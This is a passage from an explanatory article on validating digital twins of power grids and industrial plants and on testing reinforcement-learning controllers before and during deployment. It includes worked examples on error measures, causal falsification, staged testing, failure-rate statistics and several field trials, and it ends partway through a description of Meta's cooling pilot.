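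The choice of error measure also matters. A common one is the root-mean-square error between *N* predictions *P* and measurements *D*:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (P_i - D_i)^2}$$

Suppose a twin predicts a feeder's voltage every five minutes for a day, and its error is 0.002 per unit except for one hour in the evening, when it is 0.03. The RMSE is 0.0064, which seems tolerable in a band 0.10 per unit wide. But a controller that relied on this twin could let the voltage leave the band during that hour. Mertens and Denil therefore also use the maximum relative error, which reveals large errors even when they are brief.

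A storage system that NREL, the US national laboratory for renewable energy, helped to model is a good example of a twin with uneven accuracy. *Digital Twin Modeling and Validation of a Gravity Energy Storage System* (2025) compares the twin with a prototype that uses idle oil wells to store energy. While the prototype was discharging, the twin reproduced its grid power with an RMSE of 3.65% and an R² of 94.59%. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the model accounts for:

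$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (D_i - P_i)^2}{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D})^2}$$

The remaining 5.41% is a share of squared variation. Its square root is about 0.23, so the typical error was still about 23% as large as the power's typical deviation from its average. Motor torque matched much better, with an R² above 99.9%.

The twin differed notably from the prototype during charging, and the researchers had not yet found the cause. A controller for such a system decides when to charge and when to discharge, so a test on this twin would reliably cover only half of its job. The comparison also used only one charge-discharge cycle, so it cannot show whether the match holds from one cycle to the next.

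A twin's accuracy can vary within one operating mode too. The wind-turbine twin that Schena and colleagues fitted followed the simulation standing in for the real turbine well overall, but it underestimated the turbine's speed by roughly 1 radian per second (9.55 revolutions per minute), especially when the turbine was turning slowly. A policy for starting the turbine would therefore depend on the twin at the low speeds where it was least accurate.

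### Keeping the twin in step with the system

A twin needs two kinds of update. *State estimation* corrects its estimate of the system's current state, such as voltages and battery charge. *Recalibration* corrects the parameters it uses to predict what happens next, such as line resistances and battery losses.

For the state, engineers often use a Kalman filter or one of its relatives. It combines the model's prediction with the new reading *z* in the same way that Bayesian calibration combines old records with measurements:

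$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

If the prediction's standard deviation is twice the meter's, *K* is 0.8, and the filter moves the estimate 80% of the way to the reading.

These corrections can make a poor model look accurate. Suppose a battery model overestimates the stored energy by one percentage point in every five-minute step. With a correction at each step and *K* = 0.8, the error settles at a quarter of a point, and the dashboard follows the battery closely. Without corrections, the error reaches 12 points after an hour. A test of a new controller always runs without corrections, because there are no measurements of the battery under a controller that has never run it. The test therefore depends on the error that builds up over a whole simulated episode, not on the one-step error.

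Recalibration is harder. The National Academies call it an ill-posed problem, meaning that there may be no parameters that fit the data, several sets may fit equally well, or a small error in the data may cause a large error in the parameters. Methods that learn from existing data may also predict extreme events badly, because the records contain few of them.

The physical system keeps changing, so engineers have to validate its digital twin repeatedly. *Continuous validation* automates this by comparing the twin's predictions with incoming data. *Digital twin with automatic disturbance detection for an expert-controlled SAG mill* (2025) applies it to a machine that grinds ore. The software tracks prediction errors over a moving window and retrains the model when they exceed a threshold. Mertens and Denil demonstrate a similar method on a model of a port crane, re-estimating the crane's parameters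 from recent operating data when the error measures show a deviation.

A longer averaging window can detect smaller errors but reacts more slowly to large ones. Suppose a voltage model has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.003, and a change on the feeder then adds a constant error of 0.002. The average error over 100 readings has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so a threshold of 0.0009 would cause few false alarms. With one reading every five minutes, the average would cross this threshold roughly four hours after the change. A window of ten readings would need a threshold of 0.0028 to keep false alarms as rare. The average would exceed that threshold only about a fifth of the time after this change, so the alarm would switch on and off.

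An alarm that the twin no longer matches the real system doesn't identify the cause, which could be a worn component, a faulty meter or an unrecorded switch operation. If the meter is faulty, automatic recalibration makes an accurate model worse. Recalibration also makes earlier test results out of date, because the controller was tested on a previous version of the twin.

### Data from the old controller

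The twin of the grinding mill models the mill, its basic control loops and the expert system that supervises them. On test data, its prediction errors were centred on zero. Those data came from the mill running under its present expert system, so the result is good evidence for the twin's predictions under that system but much weaker evidence for its predictions under a replacement.

A feeder shows how badly this can go wrong. Ignoring a small loss term, the voltage drop along a line is *Rp* + *Xq*, where *p* and *q* are the real and reactive power. Suppose the old controller keeps a fixed power factor, as Spain's renewable plants did, so that *q* is always half of *p*. Then the records contain information only about the combination *R* + 0.5*X*. All three of these models fit them equally well:

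| Model | *R* | *X* | Drop at *p* = 1, *q* = 0.5 | Voltage change from 0.5 of reactive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

If model B is correct, ten more years of the same records would not rule out A or C. The new controller, however, adjusts *q* independently of *p*. If engineers train it on model A to remove the whole voltage error in one step, the real line responds 2.2 times as strongly as the model. Each correction then leaves an error 20% larger than the last, as in the earlier example of an inverter with the wrong gain. The twin would have passed every comparison with measurements up to deployment. A short experiment in which the inverter varied its reactive power would have exposed the error.

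*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes the same difficulty for neural networks trained on recorded data. Once such a network controls the system, its actions change the states the system visits, so its inputs no longer resemble its training data. Lippi distinguishes the error in what the network learned from closed-loop data, the error its own actions cause on deployment, and the tracking error that continues afterwards.

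The problem is smaller if the new controller stays close to the old one. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) derives an upper limit on how far real behaviour under a new controller can differ from the behaviour predicted from data. One part of that limit can be small when the new controller resembles the one that was running when the data were collected. This supports changing a controller gradually and refitting the twin after each change, although a large improvement may require a large change.

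### What records alone cannot prove

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) treat the question as one of cause and effect. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same probabilities as the real system's. Such a twin would be accurate enough for choosing a policy. They show that operating records alone, however many there are, cannot prove that a twin meets this definition.

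The proof compares the real system with a hypothetical one. The two behave identically whenever operators took a certain sequence of actions, but on the occasions when operators did something else, the hypothetical system would have responded differently to that sequence. A twin can match only one of the two systems, and the records can't be used to tell which one is real because both systems produce exactly the same records.

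When data leave out something that affected people's decisions, an inaccurate digital twin can match the data better than an accurate one. In Cornish and colleagues' example, an engineer checks a twin of a car against data from a fleet. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers know the age of their pads and avoid braking hard on old ones, so hard braking always works in the records, which don't include pad age. A twin that ignores old pads therefore matches the data well, while one that handles both kinds correctly appears less accurate.

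The same can happen on a grid, where operators may avoid switching a capacitor on certain evenings because a crew has called to say it is working nearby. If the database doesn't include the call, the records show the effect of switching only on evenings when operators considered it harmless.

The result has exceptions. Records can in principle support a proof if the actions were randomised or depended only on recorded information. Data from a fully deterministic process also avoid the problem of hidden reasons. An automatic controller that acts only on logged measurements therefore has no hidden reasons. But an automatic controller normally takes the same action for the same measurements, so the records still contain no alternative actions, as in the example with the fixed power factor.

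### Looking for errors instead

Cornish and colleagues therefore propose trying to show that the twin is wrong. Their method substitutes the best and worst possible outcomes for those nobody observed, which gives a range that must contain the true value.

Suppose that on evenings with heavy load, operators raised a transformer tap 60% of the time, and the voltage afterwards averaged 0.98. Nobody knows what raising the tap would have done on the other evenings, but assume that the voltage would have been somewhere between 0.90 and 1.10. The average voltage if operators had always raised the tap then lies between

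$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.948 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 1.10 = 1.028$$

A twin that predicts an average of 1.035 is wrong, whatever reasons the operators had. One that predicts 1.02 passes this test but may still be wrong.

The range narrows as the action becomes more common in the records. Here it is 40% as wide as the range of possible voltages, because operators did something else 40% of the time. The range can be much wider for a new controller. If the old controller would have chosen the same action as the new one in 90% of hours, independently from hour to hour, the two would match for a whole day only 8% of the time, and the records could exclude just 8% of the possible range. Cornish and colleagues obtain narrower ranges by looking at situations partway through a sequence, where the next few actions are easier to predict.

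A case study applied the method to a medical twin, the Pulse Physiology Engine, which simulates the human body. It used hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis, setting aside 5% to choose the hypotheses and using the rest to test them. The study tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 bodily quantities, corrected for the number of tests, and found errors in how the twin simulated 10 of the quantities. For example, the twin consistently underestimated skin temperature and overestimated blood sodium.

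A direct comparison with the records would sometimes have been misleading. In one pair of cases, the method refuted the twin only in the case where the twin was closer to the observed average. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a grid twin. The method also assumes that the system will behave after deployment as it did in the records, but a grid's behavior changes whenever a new solar plant connects.

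### Testing on the model used for training

Testing a controller on the same digital twin it was trained on cannot detect a mismatch between the twin and the real plant. New random scenarios make the test fairer, because the policy can't have memorised them, but they share the twin's errors. If the twin has the wrong resistance for a line, every scenario has it too, and the policy may have learned to exploit it. *Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes* (2023) warns that a policy trained on a badly matched twin will not control the real plant well.

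*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Hardware-Based Energy System Experiments* (Stevenson, Panwar and colleagues, 2023) describes an NREL hydropower project that uses a laboratory rig in which two electric motors on a common shaft imitate a turbine and a generator. The rig's speed never quite follows that of the simulated plant because of communication delays, mechanical losses and other effects that the simulation omits or models inaccurately. The researchers want a learned agent to adjust the speed signal so that the rig follows more closely.

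Training the agent on the rig would be slow and could make the rig unstable, so Stevenson and colleagues built stand-ins. A neural network learned to imitate the plant from 20 simulated changes of power, each lasting 20 seconds. For the rig, they used a low-pass filter, a simple formula that smooths and delays a signal. The agent learned to reduce the speed error during these changes and did so on seven test events. But the filter also replaced the rig in those tests, so they did not show whether the agent can correct the peculiarities of real machinery, which is its purpose. Stevenson and colleagues fairly describe this work as preparation for the hardware.

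Testing a controller on an independent model provides stronger evidence. Ideally, another team builds that model with different software and, above all, different data. Suppose each of two models has a 10% chance of missing some hazard. If the reasons are unrelated, both miss it only 1% of the time. But if half of each model's chance comes from an error in a database that both teams used, both miss it about 5% of the time, so adding the second model only halves the risk.

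Power grid models share many errors of this kind. Western utilities all used one database to study their grid before the 1996 blackout, and NERC found that wrong plant settings in owners' files carried over into the grid-wide model. Two different simulators that load the same file will give similar results, which may be wrong. An engineer can reduce this risk by testing the controller on models with deliberately different parameters, delays and load types, though this has the same limits as domain randomisation.

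### From software to the live feeder

Engineers can replace the model with reality piece by piece. Each stage can reveal failures that earlier ones could not.

| Stage | What is real | Failures it can reveal | Failures it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Nothing | Badly chosen rewards; violations in simulated weather, loads and outages | Anything missing from the model |
| Co-simulation | Nothing | Conflicts between controllers; effects of one system on another | Anything missing from all the linked models |
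| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The control computer, an inverter or both | Delays, dead bands, output limits, electrical noise, software faults | Wrong data about the rest of the grid |
| Shadow mode | The live measurements | Late or missing readings; unfamiliar conditions; implausible actions | The effects of the controller's own actions |
| Advice to operators | The measurements and the actions that operators accept | Conflicts with things that only operators know | The effects of rejected actions; behaviour at full speed |
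| Limited closed loop | Everything, within narrow limits | Wrong sensitivities; real delays; interaction with neighbouring equipment | Rare events; actions outside the limits |

**Co-simulation** links simulators with different specialities, such as the building and grid simulators that Zhang and colleagues connected. The simulators exchange data at fixed intervals, which need to be short. If two fast controllers exchange voltages only once a minute, the simulation can miss an oscillation between them, or produce one that would not occur on the real grid.

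**A hardware-in-the-loop test** connects a physical device to a simulated grid. The simulator calculates the voltage at the device's terminals and sends it to the device as an electrical signal. The device measures the signal and responds, and the simulator includes the response in its next step. Often the device is only the control computer. In a more demanding version, an amplifier produces the calculated voltage at full power, and a real inverter feeds current into the amplifier.

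The simulator has to run in real time. The gravity-storage twin runs in steps of 50 microseconds, or 20,000 a second. To reach that speed, the researchers split the model into electrical, mechanical and well parts and ran each on its own processor core. Testing at this stage would probably expose a voltage controller that is stable in software but oscillates when its measurements arrive one step late, provided the test reproduces the delays of the field equipment. If the simulated feeder has the wrong impedances, the real inverter will receive the wrong voltages, even though its response to them is realistic.

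In shadow mode, the controller receives live data and calculates actions that nobody carries out. This is a good test of the data connection. If the meter at the end of the feeder drops out and the controller keeps ordering a lower voltage, engineers will see it in the log.

Shadow mode cannot test stability, because the new controller's corrections are never applied. When the voltage is 0.04 too high, the controller that overcorrects by a factor of 2.2 recommends lowering it, which looks sensible. The old controller then fixes the problem and the next reading is normal, so the growing oscillation that the new controller would cause never appears. A policy with memory can also give misleading recommendations in shadow mode. If the policy recommends a correction and the voltage doesn't respond as expected, it may treat the feeder as insensitive and recommend a larger correction. To avoid this,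 engineers have to tell the policy which actions the old controller took.

**Advice to operators** lets the controller's better recommendations affect the grid while a person stays responsible. Liu and David describe a related arrangement, the *human-supervised* twin, which is technically able to control the system but isn't allowed to. Operators can reject advice for reasons that are missing from the data, such as the crew working nearby. This protects the grid but distorts the evidence. As in the brake-pad problem, if operators accept only the recommendations they already consider safe, those will have a good record even if the controller's other recommendations are dangerous.

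**A limited closed loop** finally gives the controller direct command of, for example, one feeder, with only small voltage changes permitted and a fallback controller ready to take over. Engineers can then run the same policy on the twin and the feeder and compare the results. *Constructing and Evaluating Digital Twins* (2024) proposes measuring a twin's quality by the average difference between the two sequences of states. This comparison addresses the old-controller problem most directly, but it requires running the new controller on the real system, so it cannot be made before the first deployment.

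Randomisation would make a trial of a new controller more informative. If both the new controller and the existing one are safe enough to use, the operator can toss a coin each morning to decide which one runs that day. The choice then doesn't depend on the weather or the operator's hunch, so the difference in average results is a fair measure of the new controller's effect.

### How many successful tests are enough?

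Suppose each test has the same probability *p* of failure and the tests are independent. The probability that *n* tests in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Rearranging it gives the *rule of three*: if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

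To show that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 tests, engineers therefore need about 300,000 tests without a failure. How long this takes depends on where they run them:

| Test | Time for 300,000 tests |
|---|---|
| One day on a live feeder | 821 years |
| One 8-second emergency in a hardware-in-the-loop test | 28 days without a pause |
| One simulated day, at the speed of Pan and colleagues' simulator | About two and a half minutes |

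Such numbers are easy to reach only in software tests, which are the least realistic. Running the same controller on a thousand feeders would cut the 821 years to about ten months, but a shared flaw could then affect all of them at once.

The meaning of a failure rate also depends on what counts as one test. If each decision is a test, a controller that acts every five minutes and fails once in 100,000 tests would fail about once a year, because it makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Consecutive decisions are also not independent. If engineers generate 300,000 scenarios by making small changes to ten recorded storm days, the number of independent situations they have tested is closer to ten than to 300,000.

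If one test fails, the engineers need about 474,000 tests in total to support the same claim. But they would probably retrain the policy to fix the problem. The count would then have to restart from zero, with fresh scenarios, because the retrained policy is a new one.

### Sampling rare failures

Most random tests are also wasted on uneventful days. The National Academies call random testing extremely inefficient for low-probability events. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 100 observed failures, and therefore about 10 million tests.

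*Importance sampling* produces more failures by drawing difficult scenarios more often than they occur in reality. It then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(s_i)\,\frac{f(s_i)}{g(s_i)}$$

Here *F* is 1 if the controller fails in scenario *s* and 0 otherwise, *f* is the real probability of *s*, and *g* is the probability that the test draws *s*.

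Suppose the controller can fail only when a certain line is out. The line is out in one test in 1,000, and the controller fails in 1% of those cases, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. If engineers simulate only outages, 10,000 tests produce about 100 failures. They weight each failure by 0.001, because the line is out in only one ordinary test in 1,000, and get an estimate of about one in 100,000 with 10% accuracy. Ordinary testing would need 10 million tests to reach the same accuracy.

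This saving depends on knowing which conditions make the controller fail. If it also fails on some ordinary days, a test that never draws ordinary days will miss those failures. The weights must also be right. If the line is really out in one test in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate.

*Multilevel splitting* needs less advance knowledge. Engineers start many simulations, keep those that come closest to failure (with the highest voltages, say), and continue several random variations of each. If there are five levels, each closer to failure than the last, and about a tenth of the runs reach each new level, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, again one in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per level, 5,000 runs in total give an error of about 20% under ideal conditions. The method works poorly for failures that arrive without warning, such as a relay that trips because someone entered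 the wrong setting.

However cleverly engineers sample, they measure the failure rate only in the twin. For the real system, a more honest limit is

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; p_{\text{twin}} + P(\text{outside})$$

where *p*<sub>twin</sub> is the rate of failure in situations that the twin reproduces correctly, and *P*(outside) is the probability of a situation that it does not. If the twin misses something that happens once in 1,000 days, the total can be as high as 101 in 100,000, even when *p*<sub>twin</sub> is one in 100,000. More simulated tests cannot reduce the larger term.

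Nobody can calculate *P*(outside) from the twin. A grid's history gives some idea of its size, and that history is not reassuring. For example, a power-flow twin could have run 300,000 tests of the Spanish grid without producing the incorrect disconnections that contributed to the Iberian blackout. The National Academies list validation under conditions not covered by the available data as an open research problem.

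### What utilities use twins for now

Utilities mostly use digital twins to inform people. BSES Rajdhani, which distributes electricity in Delhi, has built one for parts of its Janakpuri division. The Indian Express' *‘Google Maps for electricity’* calls it India's first large-scale, real-time twin of a distribution network. It combines control-room data from substations and feeders, network maps, and readings from equipment sensors and customers' smart meters. Engineers view voltages, loads and power flows on a dashboard, and software forecasts overloads and looks for early signs of equipment stress. The company also uses the twin to plan for future demand and detect theft. Since engineers make the decisions, it is a digital shadow in Kritzinger's classification.

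An official at the company said that similar systems elsewhere had cut operating costs by 2% to 4% and the time to restore supply by up to 20%. These figures come from a user, and no published comparison supports them. The National Academies' committee heard at several meetings that digital twins have received more publicity than the evidence of their success justifies.

A system like Delhi's collects much of the data needed to test a controller, including data on individual customers. To forecast an overload, its model has to predict how much power customers will draw this evening, but to test a controller it also has to predict how the voltage will respond to an unfamiliar action. The utility would therefore have to validate the model again.

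In the United States, much of the new money goes into planning and into tools that support operators. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for artificial intelligence to help manage grid operations and speed up the studies that new plants and large customers need before they connect. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads one of the mission's projects, a grid model, with partners that include utilities such as Con Edison and National Grid. The three-year, $14.2 million project is meant to run a billion simulations of new demand in a day, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. It is research on a general model, not yet a twin of any one utility's network.

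Researchers are also trying out models inside the control loop. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), for example, simulates each proposed action one step ahead before carrying it out. A twin used this way has to be accurate about the next few seconds on the grid in its current state, which is easier than being accurate about every situation a controller might meet in years of service.

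## What has happened when learned controllers were put on real equipment?

Learned controllers have run working cooling plants for months at a time and saved energy. Published results from grid control rooms come mainly from calculations on recorded data. Some systems only give advice, and a person decides which actions reach the equipment. This limits the harm these systems can do, but it also limits what a trial can reveal.

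### Advice to hydropower operators

The EU's three-year Di-Hydro project developed digital twins and forecasting tools for hydropower plants. Operators can use them to compare options, such as generating now or keeping the water for later. The project does not aim to replace the operators (Docter-Loeb, 2026, *Digital tools help hydropower plants respect nature while generating energy*).

In Austria, the testing bodies TRUSTIFAI and TÜV Austria inspected the turbine maker Global Hydro's system for measuring how fast sediment wears down a turbine. According to APA-OTS's *TRUSTIFAI und TÜV AUSTRIA schließen erfolgreiche KI-Inspektion für Global Hydro ab* (2026), the system makes recommendations but no control decisions, and it has a fallback mode. An error would most likely result in a badly timed repair.

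### The Jiangsu control-room prototype

An early attempt to bring a learned controller into a grid control room began at a research institute in San Jose, California, with funding from the State Grid Corporation of China. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a controller called Grid Mind to correct voltages on a simulated 14-bus network by changing the voltage settings of its five generators. Training varied the loads by up to 20% and, in a second experiment, also disconnected one of four lines at random. After several hundred attempts, the controller needed fewer than two actions in most cases. The design required human operators to check each action before it was carried out.

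The developers then installed a software prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast. The prototype was meant to regulate voltages and reduce losses without overloading lines. It exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and calculated each action in under 20 milliseconds, according to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*.

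The published evidence for the prototype comes from numerical studies that used real loads and voltages from snapshots of the grid, but a program calculated what each action would have done. Such a test can show that the data connection works and that the controller is fast enough, but not how the grid responds. The controller was also much faster than it needed to be, taking 20 milliseconds in a five-minute cycle.

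A follow-up paper, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), raised doubts about whether the task needed reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 10,433 snapshots from the Jiangsu control centre between January and March 2020. They trained controllers on 9,433 of them and tested on the other 1,000, again using a power-flow program instead of the grid. One controller used reinforcement learning, and another used *imitation learning*, which trains a network to copy examples of good actions. The researchers generated these examples by trying random generator settings in the simulator and keeping about 20,000 that fixed the problem.

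| Method | Average actions per test case | Unsolved cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, up to 1,000 tries | 11.98 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness | 2.91 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning, best guess only | 1 | 22 |
| Imitation learning | 1 | 21 |

The difference between 21 and 22 unsolved cases is negligible, but the imitation method trained faster and needed no reward. The reinforcement learner was sensitive to the choice of reward and failed to find a good policy when the reward for success was zero. Choosing settings at random solved a case in about 12 tries on average, so these voltage problems were fairly easy, at least in a power flow calculation.

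The test was also easier than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues split the snapshots at random. The snapshots average one every 13 minutes over the three months, so many test snapshots must closely resemble a training snapshot taken shortly before or after. Training on January and February and testing on March would have been harder.

Other grid operators have helped to build simulated tasks for learned controllers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews a series of competitions held from 2019 to 2023 in which controllers ran a simulated network. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a benchmark that researchers developed with the French operator RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and Germany's 50Hertz. It includes the operators' own rules of thumb and safety constraints, and its developers conclude that existing methods struggle with hard physical limits, uncertainty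 and long-term goals. ISO New England's researchers tested the voltage controllers described earlier on a reduced model of their own grid. No learned controller operated a live network in any of these projects.

### A pump turbine in Vienna

Researchers at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, transferred a learned control strategy from a simulator to a large laboratory machine, a reversible pump turbine. Such turbines pump water uphill when electricity is plentiful and generate electricity when the water flows back down. The faster they can switch between these modes, the more they can help balance wind and solar power.

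Starting such a machine in pump mode takes several steps. First, compressed air pushes the water away from the runner, the bladed wheel, so that the wheel can spin up with little resistance. The machine then synchronises with the grid by matching its frequency and timing, and connects. Finally, the water returns and the flow builds up to its target.

Freiin von Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Hydropower*, first did this in a physics-based simulation of the hydraulics and mechanics. They used *proximal policy optimisation*, an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update. In its usual form, it maximises

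$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where *A* is how much better an action turned out than expected, and *w* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the policy gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. This steadies the training but doesn't protect the machine. In simulation, the trained policy started the pump faster and at a lower operating cost than a conventional controller.

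The team then had to make the laboratory safe for the experiment. Bernhardt's diploma thesis, *Entwicklung und Inbetriebnahme einer Testumgebung für eine Pumpturbinenmodellmaschine* (2026), describes a risk assessment, changes to the affected components, safety functions in the control system and tests of the hazards the assessment had identified. Bernhardt also started the pump without the learned controller and found noticeable communication delays and inertia. The measurements provided a baseline for later tests and could be fed back into the simulation model.

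For the final experiment in *Reinforcement learning-based real-time control of a reversible pump turbine*, Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues (2026) trained and checked the policy offline on a digital twin. They then converted it into readable rules and ran those on the 400-kilowatt machine. The start-up took over 30% less time than with a conventional controller. The machine synchronised and reached its target flow sooner, using a strategy the researchers call non-intuitive. However, model errors and delays limited how well the strategy transferred.

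An example with made-up numbers shows how a delay can spoil a rule. Suppose the machine gains 5% of its full speed every second, and training finds that a valve should open at 90%. If the signal and the valve together take 0.6 seconds, the valve opens at 93% instead. An engineer can correct a written rule by changing the threshold to 87%, but to correct a neural network, they would probably have to add the delay to the simulator and train again.

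This is good evidence that a strategy found on a digital twin can work on real machinery. But the result comes from one machine and one conventional start-up sequence. Commercial pump turbines can be hundreds of times more powerful, with long water tunnels in which a faster start could cause larger pressure surges. The Austrian agency FFG, which funded the project, lists a laboratory test as the project's goal.

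### Rules in place of the network

*Policy distillation* means fitting a simpler controller to the behaviour of a trained one. A typical procedure for turning a network into rules is:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Fit a short list of rules, or a small decision tree, that reproduces those actions.
3. Run the rules in the simulator and record what the network would have done in the states they reach.
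4. Add these examples, fit the rules again and repeat.

Without steps 3 and 4, small disagreements between the rules and the network can add up. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, about 63% of start-ups with 100 decisions will contain at least one. Any mismatch can bring the machine into a state that the network never visited in step 1, where nobody has checked the rules.

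An engineer can check readable rules line by line for dangerous commands, and an ordinary industrial controller can run them. A list with only a few thresholds also has few enough combinations to test thoroughly.

The network never controlled the machine, so the Vienna experiment tested the strategy that training had discovered and gives little indication of how the network itself would have handled late or noisy measurements. The experiment was more cautious than the project had first described. In an earlier conference abstract, Tubeuf planned to transfer the trained policy itself to the machine. In FFG's project description, the learning algorithm adapts its strategy to real conditions, which fixed rules can't do unless someone rewrites them.

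For a pump start-up this seems a sensible trade, because the machine goes through much the same sequence every time. It would be harder to do this for a feeder whose topology keeps changing, because a list of rules that covered every case might be too long to read. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the faster start-up. If a short list of rules can produce it, an ordinary optimisation program might have found a similar sequence. A comparison with an optimised conventional sequence would help to answer this.

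### A month in an occupied house

Home heating is a low-risk use of learned control, but residents notice mistakes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared two controllers in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. Each ran the heat pump for one month by adjusting the thermostat's setpoint.

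One was a *model predictive controller*, which repeatedly uses a model of the house to plan its next actions. The other was a reinforcement learner that first imitated historical operation and then kept adapting. It used no building simulator, because building an accurate one for every house would take much of the effort that learning is supposed to save. The researchers planned to use an existing method, Gnu-RL, but had to modify it heavily because it proved unworkable in practice.

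| | Predictive controller | Reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved compared with a constant setpoint | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4% to 30.9% | 2.6% to 38.3% |
| Reports of discomfort | None | 3 |
| Estimated work for another house | 9 days | 6 days |

The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the trial does not show that either controller saved more. The learner also kept the house cooler, which may explain part of its saving. One complaint came shortly after the start, while the learner was still adapting, and two came midway through the month. The learner's clearest advantage was that it needed less engineering time, though the estimate of the time needed for another house is based on the researchers' experience with only one.

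Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where a predictive controller saved just over 50% and a reinforcement learning controller saved 48%. Controller failures there were often caused by communication errors between pieces of software rather than by the control algorithm.

### Commercial cooling plants

Data-centre cooling became the best-known application in 2016, when Google reported that machine learning from its DeepMind laboratory had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says operators still cite this figure, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes another early system, which controlled fans and water flow in a large data centre. It learned a simple linear model by making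 small, safe, random changes to the equipment, then used the model to plan.

DeepMind and Google later conducted a much better documented trial with Trane, a maker of building-control systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes live experiments at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site the controller ran the chiller plant, which produces cold water for the air conditioning. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings.

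The trial used no simulator, so it tests learning from plant data and not transfer from a model. A group of neural networks, each trained from a different random start, predicted the energy use and the effect on each limit. The controller generated about 100,000 possible actions and normally chose

$$\arg\min_a \left[\mu_E(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

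Here μ<sub>E</sub> is the networks' average prediction of energy use, σ<sub>E</sub> is how much they disagree, and α sets the weight of that disagreement. The second expression applies the same caution to a measured quantity *c* with limit *u*. Suppose the networks predict 480 kilowatts for one action, with a disagreement of 30, and 490 for another, with a disagreement of 5. With α = 1 the scores are 510 and 495, so the controller picks the second. The controller occasionally explored by subtracting the disagreement instead of adding it, which in this example would favour the first action because there is more to learn from it.

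The old and new controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane's engineers had tuned the old controller's rules beforehand, which made the comparison stricter. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, so they might be lower over a full year in a hot climate.

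The building management system checked each action and could modify it, and staff could return control to the old rules. Even so, several things went wrong:

- **The first models ignored the actions.** The old rules had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use well without learning what those settings did. Engineers found this by changing a setting slightly in the model and comparing the predicted effect with the one they expected.
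- **The limits conflicted.** The plant managers' requirements became 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. Some combinations left no permitted action at all.
- **Some limits were broken.** The learned controller broke limits on measurements about as often as the old rules did. In some cases the limits had been too tight for either controller.
- **The plant changed.** Temperature sensors drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. Chillers became less efficient as they got dirty, and recovered once cleaned.

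The first of these is a real example of the problem with data from an old controller.

### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Meta's system is a closer example of transfer from simulation because the company trained it in a simulator before giving it direct control. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021 in one data-centre region. The policy sets how much outside air the fans push into the server halls. To train it, Meta started from recorded situations, tried different airflows in a physics-based simulator, and taught the policy to reproduce those with the best results. The simulator also covers conditions missing from the records.

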